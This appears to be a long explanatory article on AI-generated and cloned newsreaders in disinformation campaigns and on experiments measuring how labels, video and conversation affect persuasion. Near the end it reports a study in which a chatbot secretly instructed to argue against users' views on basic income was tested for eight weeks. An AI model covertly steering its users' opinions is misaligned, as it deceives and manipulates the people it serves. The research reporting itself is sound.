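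CNA had reported a similar campaign on YouTube a few months earlier. In February 2026, it analysed nearly 300 AI-generated videos in Chinese from more than 30 channels. About seven in ten attacked Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and spread conspiracy theories about political infighting. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the videos had drawn millions of views since late 2025, and YouTube closed the channels CNA had flagged.

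### True events with false additions

Many of the TikTok videos started with real news and then added a claim that did not follow from it. One presented the closure of an ExxonMobil plant in Singapore as proof that the country was in decline. Another started with the full opening of China's Hainan Free Trade Port in December and then claimed that Singapore's dominance as a port was about to collapse. Others correctly said that Singapore had been China's largest foreign investor since 2013, but then argued that Singapore had prospered by aligning itself with China's rise and implied that other countries should do the same.

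A viewer who looks up the plant closure will find that it happened, and may conclude that the account is reliable. The false part is harder to check. A fact-checker can show that a minister never made a particular request, but there is no record to check a prediction about a port against, and economists can disagree for years about why a country became rich.

The YouTube network that DFRLab studied placed fabricated events among accurate news summaries. In January 2026, a channel called Expert News reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the Ukrainian port in Mykolaiv, which had not happened. The channels delivered true and false reports in the same tone and style, so viewers could not tell them apart by their delivery.

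Casual checking offers little protection against this mixture. If a channel posts nine accurate reports and one invented one, a viewer who checks a single report at random has a 90% chance of picking an accurate one. A viewer who checks three still has a 70% chance of missing the invented report, and will then have three accurate reports as a reason to trust the channel. It is safer to check each surprising claim separately, and to search for the claim itself rather than the event used to introduce it.

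### Clones of real newsreaders

In the summer of 2025, a TikTok account posted videos in which Enrique Acevedo, an anchor for the Spanish-language broadcaster TelevisaUnivision, appeared to warn that a secret US law would let the government abduct children starting on 11 August. The law did not exist, and Acevedo never recorded the warning. He told Mantzarlis (2025, *Dozens of TikTok accounts use AI avatars of real journalists*) that the clones were hijacking the trust he had built with audiences over the years.

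The account posted the warning 19 times, changing the date so the law always seemed about to take effect. On television, regular viewers would have noticed the date kept passing. TikTok shows people individual clips, often from accounts they don't follow, so many viewers would have seen only one version.

One of the posts reached 3.7 million views. Many commenters shared prayers for their children's protection, which is better evidence than a view count that people believed the story. But some may have prayed just in case it was true.

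Mantzarlis found 88 accounts using AI avatars of real journalists to spread stories about kidnapped children. Other accounts imitate news outlets. Indicator's *101 TikTok accounts masquerading as real news spread misinformation to millions* describes accounts with a combined 5.5 million followers, some of which used recognisable logos. In Uganda, a TikTok account cloned the faces and voices of presenters from NBS Television. Nile Post's *FACT-CHECK* warned that such videos could reduce trust in genuine news.

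Clones of other well-known people also comment on the news. NUS Computing's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* describes another CNA investigation, which found clips of a cloned Jack Ma, the Chinese businessman, with more than a million views in total. Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, said "detection does not equal rejection" about viewers who half-suspect that such videos are synthetic but keep watching.

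Sadek and Turner (2026), in *Pundit by Prompt*, found more than 140 YouTube channels with deepfakes of journalists, academics and business leaders, including the American television host Rachel Maddow. They also found more than 150 accounts on several platforms that used invented commentators. Most of the YouTube videos carried a label saying the content was altered or synthetic, but the accounts attracted subscribers, some of whom asked the commentators questions. It isn't clear whether these subscribers had missed the label or didn't mind it.

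### A presenter on a hijacked channel

In December 2023, hackers calling themselves For Humanity interrupted television streams in the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Canada with a fake news broadcast. An apparently AI-generated anchor introduced what the hackers said were images of Palestinians injured and killed in Israeli military operations. Microsoft's *Iran surges cyber-enabled influence operations in support of Hamas* attributes the operation to Cotton Sandstorm, a group run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and describes it as an early case of an Iranian operation making AI a key part of its message.

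A hijacker reaches a channel's existing audience, and could also benefit from the channel's reputation if viewers thought the bulletin was genuine. For Humanity gave up that second advantage by announcing the hack. Before the anchor appeared, some viewers in the Emirates saw a notice that read, "We have no choice but to hack to deliver this message to you", according to L'Orient Today's *Microsoft publishes report on Iranian cyberattacks*. Because these viewers knew the broadcaster was not responsible for the report, the hack probably gained little of their trust, even though it got their attention.

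Microsoft does not report how many people saw the broadcast or what they thought of it. The hackers also posted videos of the disruption on Telegram, so they may have wanted to publicize the hack as much as to make viewers believe the bulletin. Microsoft's *Iran accelerates cyber ops against Israel from chaotic start* suggests that Iran used its operations in the war as much to appear influential as to have a concrete effect.

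### What the view counts can show

The reported audiences range from a few hundred views to more than a billion, but each figure needs a different qualification:

| Case | Presenter | Reported reach | Main problem with the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf News | Stock avatars | No video above 300 views | Very few videos |
| House of News | Stock avatars | Nearly 716,000 views | Advertising supplied part of the audience |
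| Hijacked streams | AI anchor | Unknown | Only reports of disruption in three countries |
| Fake Acevedo warning | Clone | 3.7 million views for one post | Popular example, not an average |
| Singapore and Malaysia network | AI-generated, altered or copied women | More than 3 million views | Unknown number of people |
| War coverage on YouTube | AI anchors on 5 of 26 channels | More than 1.8 billion views | Mostly from one channel |
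| Pro-Rodríguez newscasts | Human actors | More than 47.5 million views | Advertising supplied part of the audience |

AI makes videos faster and cheaper to produce, but these figures are not evidence that an AI presenter attracts an audience by itself. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a review of influence operations that use AI, found that the operations had increased in speed and scale while the quality of their content remained low.

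Cheap production can still help an operator reach many people, because it allows many attempts. Suppose that one video in 500 becomes popular and that each succeeds or fails independently. The chance that at least one of *n* videos becomes popular is:

1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ

The chance is about 0.4% for two videos, as in the Wolf News campaign, and about 67% for 550 videos of the same quality, as in the TikTok network. A platform may promote or remove a network's videos together, so they do not succeed or fail independently, but the example shows why an operator might put up with hundreds of failures.

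### Propaganda or profit

Investigators have found it harder to link the large networks of 2025 and 2026 to governments than to link Spamouflage to China. Sadek and Turner found recurring anti-Western and pro-China commentary but could not identify who ran the accounts or confirm that they belonged to a single network. One invented commentator appeared on so many channels that social media users turned it into a meme. The commentators also discussed gold, silver and investment, and Sadek and Turner concluded that some of the accounts may have been run to make money.

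DFRLab did not attribute the YouTube war channels to a state either. It saw advertisements on their videos but could not establish whether the operators received any of the revenue. Several channels switched together from covering Armenia and Azerbaijan to covering Ukraine, and some later turned to Iran. Switching like this makes more sense for an operator seeking whichever war draws the most viewers than for a government with a fixed political aim.

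The TikTok network kept to a narrower set of claims about China's influence over Singapore, which fits a political campaign better, though profit could also explain it. Kok and Yew (2026) report in *Inside China’s traffic-driven self-media commentary industry that turns clicks into yuan* that independent creators in China work mainly for commercial reasons and see sensational stories about foreign countries as low-risk and profitable. A video that flatters Chinese audiences could earn money without instructions from Beijing.

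The motive makes little difference to a viewer who believes a false report, but it affects which remedies would work. Taking away advertising revenue could put a commercial operator out of business, while a government could pay the costs itself.

### Presenters that protect journalists

In 2024, Connectas, a journalism organisation based in Colombia, created two AI presenters, El Pana ("the friend") and La Chama ("the girl"), to read headlines about Venezuela so that reporters did not have to show their faces and risk becoming targets of a government crackdown. El Pana looked and moved realistically, according to Reuters' *Venezuela's newest news agency says AI anchors protect reporters amid government crackdown* (2024). But the presenters told their audience, "We want to tell you that we are not real," as GZERO Media's *Meet Venezuela's new AI broadcasters* recounts.

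House of News had used much the same technology the year before, and a viewer could not have told from the presenters' faces which broadcaster was honest. House of News hid its backers and passed its avatars off as journalists. Connectas put its name to the project and said that the presenters were AI, though it hid the reporters' identities.

Because the reporters' identities are secret, viewers can't look up their past work or judge whether they have conflicts of interest. Viewers have to trust Connectas to have chosen good journalists and checked their reports, which is hard for those who have never heard of it. An anonymous human voice would also have protected the reporters, and nobody has tested whether Venezuelans would have trusted it more than the avatars.

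## Whether lower trust in the presenter weakens the message

Many people expect labels on synthetic presenters to protect audiences from propaganda by lowering trust in the presenter, which should make audiences harder to persuade. Experiments on disclosure give some support to the claim that labels lower trust, although the drop is usually small. The claim that lower trust makes people harder to persuade comes from source credibility theory, which holds that people accept a message mainly because they find the speaker trustworthy and expert. Researchers have tested that claim less often, and their results conflict.

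Even if both steps are right, a label may do little to persuasion, because the effects multiply:

loss of persuasion = loss of trust × persuasion lost for each unit of trust

Suppose a label lowers trust by 0.2 standard deviations, which is roughly what several disclosure experiments found. Suppose also that losing one standard deviation of trust reduces persuasion by 0.3 standard deviations, which is only a guess. The label would then weaken the message by 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 8,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Most studies are far smaller, so the most informative ones are those in which trust fell a lot.

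### Less trust, similar intentions

In *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, Sartore and Signori report that women trusted an AI avatar much less than a human professional, but their intentions to follow its recommendation were no lower. They recruited 338 women aged 40 to 80 online and showed each of them a recommendation either to have a mammogram, an X-ray that screens for breast cancer, or to start psychotherapy. Some women received it from a human physician or psychotherapist. Others received the same words from a realistic avatar of the same person, openly labelled as an AI assistant. The materials appear to have been pictures with text, so the women would have seen a face and a label but heard no voice.

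The women then rated how likely they were to book an appointment, look for more information and recommend the service to others.

| Average out of 7 | AI avatar | Human | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the source | 5.08 | 5.73 | 0.50 in the human's favour |
| Accuracy of the message | 5.25 | 5.64 | 0.29 in the human's favour |
| Intention to act | 4.82 | 4.72 | 0.06 in the avatar's favour |

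The group sizes (174 and 164) and the spread of scores give a rough 95% interval for the gap in intention:

standard error ≈ √(1.64²/174 + 1.78²/164) ≈ 0.19

0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.19 ≈ −0.27 to 0.47 points

Sartore and Signori call the two intentions statistically equivalent, but they did not run an equivalence test. The interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.27 standard deviations, so the result would fail a test that allowed a difference of 0.2 in either direction. It would fail only because the avatar might have done better than the human, and the data are evidence against a large loss. If a drop of one standard deviation in trust lowered intention by a full standard deviation, the avatar would have lowered intention by about 0.85 points. If the same drop in trust lowered intention by only 0.3 standard deviations, the loss would have been about 0.26 points, which the data can't quite rule out.

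The avatar may also have had advantages that outweighed the lost trust. Under the same title, Sartore and Signori (2026) describe a version of the study with 373 Italian-speaking women aged 40 to 74, in which the AI psychotherapist offered help through an app. The women were more willing to start psychotherapy with the AI than with the human, but the result for mammography was inconclusive. An app is easier to try than an appointment, and some people may find it less embarrassing.

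The 338-woman version shows signs of a similar split. Its statistics imply that intention was roughly 0.4 points higher with the avatar than with the human for one kind of advice and 0.3 points lower for the other, a difference of about 0.7 points. If psychotherapy was again the topic that favoured the AI, the avatar may have left women slightly less inclined to get a mammogram than the human did, and this would not be visible in the overall average.

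Sartore and Signori write that the women found the avatar eerier than the human, but their table gives the avatar a lower average eeriness score, 4.38 against 5.25. They may have swapped the columns or scored the scale so that a high number meant less eerie. The eeriness result needs correcting before anybody relies on it, but the trust and intention figures don't depend on it.

The women only said what they intended to do, and nobody checked who booked an appointment. Kim and colleagues' radio experiment, where intentions also held up despite lower credibility, likewise measured only intentions.

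### Labels that people believed

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Participants first rated their support for one of four policy proposals, such as paying salaries to college athletes, from 0 to 100. They then read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of the proposal. A label attributed the message to an expert AI model for some participants and to a human policy expert for others, while the rest saw no label. Afterwards, participants rated their support again.

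Support rose by 9.74 points on average. About 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it, but it made no significant difference to how far they moved:

| Comparison | Difference in persuasion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label compared with no label | +0.11 points | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label compared with human label | −1.04 points | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label compared with human label, leaving out people who doubted their label | −1.82 points | −3.74 to 0.10 |

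At the edge of the first interval, the AI label would have removed about 18% of the message's effect, so the message kept most of its persuasive power. The comparison with a human expert is less certain. Among people who believed their label, the difference between the AI and human labels fell just short of statistical significance. However, more people doubted the human label than the AI one, so excluding the doubters makes the groups less comparable. The gap was larger among older people, whose views moved about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

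The experiment is good evidence that an AI label can leave persuasion intact, but weaker evidence about the link between trust and persuasion, because the label did not significantly lower ratings of the message's accuracy either. If the label did not reduce credibility, there is little reason to expect it to have weakened the message. Calling the AI an "expert" may have protected the message's credibility, and Gallegos and colleagues also point out that a logical, factual text may depend less on its author than an emotional appeal would. Hedrih's (2026) PsyPost article on AI labels describes the same experiment, so it isn't separate evidence.

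Two other studies seem to contradict this result, but they asked people how persuasive a text seemed, and a reader can call an argument weak while still moving some way towards its conclusion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments to be significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. Ji et al. (2026) found the same for "AI-written" labels in research on countering health misinformation. The survey also covers a study in which learning that AI had written some advice made people rate its source as less competent but did not change their intention to use or share the advice.

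### Videos that people recognised as fake

Viewers who know that a newsreader is synthetic can still reasonably believe the report. By contrast, if a fake video shows a real person, such as a politician, saying something she never said, viewers who know it is fake have no reason to hold the words against her, though some apparently do.

In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber tested deepfakes of two politicians on more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Petrova (2026) describes the experiment in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. The American video made the Democrat Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the people who stormed the US Capitol. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat,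 appear to attack immigrants. Other participants watched genuine speeches.

People found the fake speeches far less believable than the genuine ones but still thought less of the politicians after watching them. The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters. Fact-checks lowered belief in the videos further but did not repair the politicians' reputations, although most of the damage to both had faded within a week. The videos did not persuade people of what the politicians appeared to say. Americans who watched the fake Pelosi video, for example, did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

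Even if a video's average believability rating was low, a minority of viewers could have believed it and brought down the politician's rating on their own. The fact-checks are stronger evidence against this explanation than the averages are, because they reduced belief and so should have restored some of the politician's reputation if believers alone had caused the damage. Viewers might similarly think less of a newsreader whose face somebody has cloned, even after learning that the clip was fake.

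In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) looked separately at people who said they knew the video they watched was fake. In their second experiment, 275 Americans watched a fictional official, John Carter, appear to admit to taking a bribe. They rated his guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"). A comparison group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine hid the incriminating words.

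| What people saw | Average rating of guilt |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, with a general warning that such videos exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, with a warning that this video was one | 0.62 |
| Confession hidden by noise | −0.29 |

The specific warning removed about 63% of the video's effect:

(2.14 − 0.62) ÷ (2.14 + 0.29) ≈ 0.63

Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so the true share could be quite different. But viewers who had seen either warning and said the video was fake still rated Carter guiltier, at 0.43, than people who had not heard the confession. The general warning did not make people more likely to call the video fake, yet it lowered their guilt ratings almost as much as the specific warning did. It also lowered guilt ratings among people who watched a real actor's confession, so it seems to have made viewers more cautious about video in general.

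Carter was fictional, which may explain part of the result. Participants had little to go on except the video, and some may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to base their answers on it even if they didn't believe it. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. If the official were real, viewers could draw on what they already knew about him.

### When credibility does change minds

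Researchers can test directly whether credibility affects persuasion by changing what the audience thinks of a speaker while keeping the speech the same. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. In their study, 1,250 people in Britain read about a fictional hit-and-run, and about 1,000 of them then watched an AI-generated woman claim she had seen a local politician at the wheel.

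A voiceover introduced the woman in the video either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Half the viewers also saw a warning that the video was a deepfake and that its content was likely false.

Viewers who heard about the fraud convictions rated the politician less guilty, by a standardised difference of about 0.68. The warning that the witness was fake lowered guilt ratings by about 0.50 on average. So credibility can matter a great deal, and here the witness's supposed character mattered more than the warning. Together, the convictions and the warning removed only about half of the video's influence. The warning lowered guilt ratings more for the doctor (about 0.73) than for the socialite (0.27), perhaps because the socialite already had less influence.

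In an earlier experiment by Spearing and colleagues, British viewers rated the witness as more reliable and blamed the politician more when the witness had an Indian accent, so credibility and influence again moved together. The researchers had expected the accent to make the witness less credible. They suspect that British viewers could hear the flaws in a synthetic British voice more easily.

A newsreader's credibility probably matters less than a witness's, because a newsreader repeats what reporters have gathered, while the woman's word was the only evidence against the politician. A fraud conviction is also a much better reason to doubt somebody than an AI label.

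An AI speaker can weaken a message too. In *The detachment of responsibility*, Wang, Wu and Ni (2026) showed 211 people in China a video recommending pancreatic cancer screening. The speaker was either a real man or an AI clone of him, introduced as a cancer doctor or a video blogger. Viewers' intention to get screened averaged 5.80 on a seven-point scale for the man and 5.44 for the clone, a standardised difference of 0.44. Chen and colleagues found a much larger loss with their digital anchors.

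Sartore and Signori suggest that avatars did worse in earlier cancer-screening research because the researchers had hidden them or only partly disclosed them. That doesn't fit the study by Wang and colleagues, who labeled their clone's video as AI-generated and excluded anyone who could not say whether the speaker was human. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. If the avatar did lower intentions to have a mammogram by about 0.3 points, that is close to the 0.36 points that the clone lost in China. The psychotherapy result would then be the exception, and the app could explain it.

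Wang and colleagues propose that people followed the clone's advice less because they did not hold it responsible for what it said. The researchers asked participants how responsible the speaker was for the information's validity, accuracy and consequences. The clone scored lower, especially when it played the doctor, and these scores statistically accounted for most of its disadvantage. Trustworthiness did not significantly explain it. But the comparison was uneven because the researchers measured responsibility with three questions and trustworthiness with one, and a single question usually gives noisier results. The analysis also rests on correlations, and people who already wanted to be screened may have thought better of whoever recommended screening.

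If responsibility is what matters, a broadcaster could keep a synthetic newsreader and have a named editor take responsibility for the report on screen, though nobody seems to have tested this. The Chinese experiment suggests that naming the scriptwriter would not be enough, since the researchers told all participants that the man himself had written his clone's words.

### When people should care who is speaking

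The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, is one explanation for the conflicting results. "Elaboration" means thinking carefully about a message. People tend to judge the arguments (the central route) when a subject affects them personally, and to rely on cues such as who is speaking (the peripheral route) when it doesn't.

When Mia announces on the imaginary Harbour TV that the tap water is safe again, a father in the old town who is about to mix baby formula will want to know who tested the water and what they found. Someone across the city, half listening while cooking, may judge the announcement only by whether Mia seems reliable. An AI label on Mia should therefore affect the second viewer more.

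Sartore and Signori use the model to explain their result by saying that the women cared about their health, so they weighed the advice and ignored its source. But the study did not measure how relevant the women found the advice, and it had no low-stakes topic for comparison. This table compares their study with others as a rough test of the explanation. The stakes are guesses based on the topics.

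| Experiment | Topic | Likely stakes for the audience | Did the human persuade more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Little-discussed policies | Low | No significant difference |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | Policy on plastic pollution | Fairly low | Yes, by a very large margin |
| Kim and colleagues | Severe weather | High | No significant difference |
| Sartore and Signori | Mammography and psychotherapy | High | No significant difference overall |
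| Wang and colleagues | Cancer screening | High | Yes, by a moderate margin |

Three of the five results fit the model, but those for the policy messages don't. Few Americans have a personal stake in geoengineering or college athletes' pay, so the label should have mattered more than it did. People who knew little about the policy also didn't react more strongly to the label. One possible reason is that participants in a paid survey expect questions and read carefully, even about subjects they would ignore at home. If so, experiments would understate how much a label affects a distracted viewer.

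The cancer-screening result doesn't fit either, since the audience had every reason to concentrate on the medical advice. But the source can be part of the evidence even for people who think carefully about a message. A patient weighing a frightening recommendation might reasonably ask whether anyone will be held responsible if it is wrong, just as a juror would want to know about a witness's fraud convictions.

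Ji et al. support the model more directly. They found that the "AI-written" label reduced perceived persuasiveness less when something drew attention to the quality of the argument. A test with a synthetic presenter could show a bulletin about a chemical leak to people who live beside the factory and to people 200 miles away. Some in each group would hear strong evidence that the area was safe and others weak evidence, with or without an AI label. If Petty and Cacioppo are right, the strength of the evidence should matter more to the neighbours, and the label should matter more to the people far away.

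### Whether people keep watching

All of these experiments showed people the message, but outside a study, viewers who dislike a presenter can switch off. If a label didn't change the effect on each viewer but made one in five switch off, the bulletin's total persuasive effect would fall by about a fifth. It would fall by less if those who left were sceptics the bulletin wouldn't have persuaded anyway.

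In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain about how they felt about such outreach before it happened. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to discuss it. The description said whether a human or an AI chatbot would do the talking, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

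| Effect of using AI instead of a human, in points on a seven-point scale | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Acceptability of the contact | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Feeling of a threat to one's freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |

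Every effect except the first was significant. Participants only imagined the conversation, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, so the findings don't contradict those of Gallegos and colleagues.

The answers about avoidance are ambiguous. AI did not make people less willing to take part in this conversation, but it made them more inclined to avoid campaigns later. In Britain, people who usually avoid political discussion were more receptive to the AI, perhaps because arguing with a machine is less awkward, and their interest may have offset other people's reluctance. This would not apply to a news bulletin, which involves no conversation. Zoizner and colleagues' experiment is more comparable to news, and it found that naming AI as the author made people less likely to choose a political post to read.

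When the campaign aimed to persuade, people's sense of a threat to their freedom rose by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in Britain, three to five times as much as when it used AI. A caption naming a bulletin's sponsor and purpose might therefore put viewers on their guard more effectively than one saying only that AI made the presenter.

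## How much a presenter on video adds to AI persuasion

Someone using AI to persuade people can vary the script, the medium, whether the audience can reply, and how often people encounter the message. A synthetic presenter changes only the medium, unless it can also hold a conversation. So striking results from AI chatbots don't show that a newsreader made with similar technology would be as persuasive. Researchers have mostly studied these four factors separately, using political topics. The script seems to matter most, and video by itself adds little.

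### Video compared with text

The best baseline is a study from before AI video was convincing. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested 72 real clips on 7,609 Americans: 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube videos about Covid-19. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch the clip, read a detailed transcript of it or see nothing.

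They then asked participants whether the event had really happened, such as whether Senator Bernie Sanders had said that public college should be free. They also asked whether participants agreed with the message itself.

| Difference, in standard deviations | Political advertisements | Covid-19 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened: video compared with transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
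| Agreement with the message: video compared with transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message: transcript compared with nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Compared with text, video made people more confident that Sanders had said the words but barely more inclined to agree with him. With a gap in agreement of 0.08 to 0.11, a randomly chosen viewer would agree more strongly than a randomly chosen reader about 52 or 53 times in 100.

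The transcripts also had little persuasive effect. For the advertisements, the total effect of video was about 0.15 (0.07 from the words and 0.08 from everything else), so video was roughly twice as persuasive as a transcript, but its effect was still small. This comparison may overstate video's advantage over text, because a transcript is probably less engaging than an article written to be read.

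Video makes it easier to believe that the person shown said the words. This matters most for a cloned newsreader, which works only if viewers think the real newsreader said them. An invented presenter doesn't depend on that belief, so video's smaller effect on agreement is the better guide to how much video adds to its persuasiveness.

In a more recent experiment, *Let's Get Reel* (2026), political scientists presented a foreign policy scenario as an AI-generated video, a long text with AI images, a plain long text or a short text. The video changed policy preferences and emotions about as much as the plain long text, and marginally less than the text with images. The researchers, who had registered their plans in advance, had expected the video to have the strongest effects. All three longer versions beat the short text on every measure except attentiveness, so the amount of detail apparently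 mattered more than the medium.

This study doesn't prove that AI video has no advantage. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups takes about 3,140 people, and an advantage that small would match Wittenberg and colleagues' result. The study was also meant to find a better way to present scenarios in surveys, not to test newsreaders.

Video can make a false report more credible when the footage looks like evidence. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans false stories claiming that a missile had hit the missing airliner MH370 or that the Russian and Ukrainian presidents had agreed a deal to end the war in Ukraine. Each story came as text alone, with an AI-generated still image, or with a real video taken out of context.

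In an experiment by Hameleers and van der Meer, the format made no difference to the credibility of the MH370 story. For the Ukraine story, people found the version with real video more credible than the text version and, by a smaller margin, the version with an AI image. Fact-checks lowered credibility by similar amounts in all formats. The experiment took place in December 2023 and did not use AI video, so it provides little evidence about current video generators. Footage of two presidents together could seem to confirm a peace deal, whereas footage of a newsreader shows only that somebody announced one.

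Even fabricated footage of a politician may be no more convincing than text. PoliSciData's *Deepfakes Fool Voters* describes research on 5,750 Americans in which deepfakes of public officials fooled people no more than false headlines or audio did. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may not beat plain text* suggests the same for false stories about Irish politicians.

### What conversation adds

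Conversation with AI can change political opinions more than a single AI-written message can. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models by text. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Some people read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation.

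With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the conversation moved opinions 2.94 points further than the message did, an advantage of 41%. With GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.60 points, or 52%. Dividing the points by the percentages gives the effect of the message alone:

GPT-4o: 2.94 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 7.2 points

GPT-4.5: 3.60 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 6.9 points

The conversations therefore moved opinions by about 10 points in total, and a short message achieved about 7 of those without any conversation.

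Like the message, an ordinary synthetic newsreader gives everyone the same words and can't respond to an objection. It could read the whole message aloud in one minute at 200 words a minute, the pace of the radio weather bulletin in Kim and colleagues' experiment. If the medium made no difference, that minute might move attentive viewers by about 7 points. But this figure comes from paid participants who read a one-sided argument and gave their opinion straight afterwards. People at home may watch a bulletin less attentively and may already have heard the arguments.

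The AI's ability to reply may not be the only reason for the extra 3 points, either. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so the AI could present far more information than a 200-word message contains. A newsreader could close some of the gap by talking for longer, if viewers kept watching.

The percentages may also overstate how much more conversation adds to persuasion than video does. If individual opinions had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, which is a guess, the advantage of conversation would be about 0.10 to 0.14 standard deviations, only slightly more than the 0.08 to 0.11 by which video beat a transcript.

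Comparisons between chatbots and advertisements are even harder to interpret. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated* describes a study in which chats of about six minutes moved American voters by nearly four points, more than video advertisements usually do. But a chat of several minutes contains much more argument than a short advertisement, so these results don't separate the effect of conversation from that of the script.

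### What the script adds

Changing what the AI said made as much difference as letting people reply. Hackenburg and colleagues tested different instructions and found that telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, so a broadcaster loses little by having to give everyone the same script.

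Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. However, the methods that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. A news bulletin with many factual claims could therefore be more persuasive but less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, and by 4.1 after they had practised against it. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

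A presenter could deliver that much information in about ten minutes, speaking at 200 words a minute. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words in all, or about 294 words per reply over roughly 6.5 turns. Viewers might absorb less than readers, because they can't skim or reread a broadcast. A human newsreader could read the same words, so the script's advantage doesn't depend on a synthetic presenter.

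The table ranks the measured effects, using the assumed spread of 25 to 30 points to convert the video result:

| What changed | Comparison | Difference in opinion, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Script and speed | Unrestricted AI replies or replies of human length and speed | 4.2 points |
| Script | Two versions of GPT-4o with different training | 3.5 points |
| Conversation | Dialogue or a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
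| Script | Told to provide facts or told only to persuade | 2.3 points |
| Medium | Video or a transcript | Perhaps 2 to 3 points |
| Medium | AI video or a plain long text | No significant difference |

The order could change if researchers varied each factor by a different amount. An excellent script might beat a dull one by far more than 4 points, and a badly animated presenter might persuade less than text. But nothing in the table suggests that video is the main source of AI's persuasive power.

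### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

These experiments ensured that people received the message, which real persuaders can't do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use AI for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot with common features such as web search and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when participants were used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

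For the next eight weeks, one group used the ordinary chatbot. A second group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. A third group used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

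Velez and colleagues tried to create favorable conditions for covert persuasion. They chose a topic on which many Americans lack firm opinions and which comes up easily in talk about jobs and money. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

| Change towards the view the AI argued for | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
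| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| In a hypothetical vote on paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |

One open attempt at persuasion was about ten times as effective as eight weeks of covert attempts. Velez and colleagues explain the gap by noting that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations and had reached a third of the group after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject.

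Low exposure is only part of the explanation. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the average effect on them was:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The covert messages were probably weaker, because the covert chatbot typically devoted 54 words per conversation to basic income, compared with 212 for the overt one. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with fewer, but they were no more persuaded.

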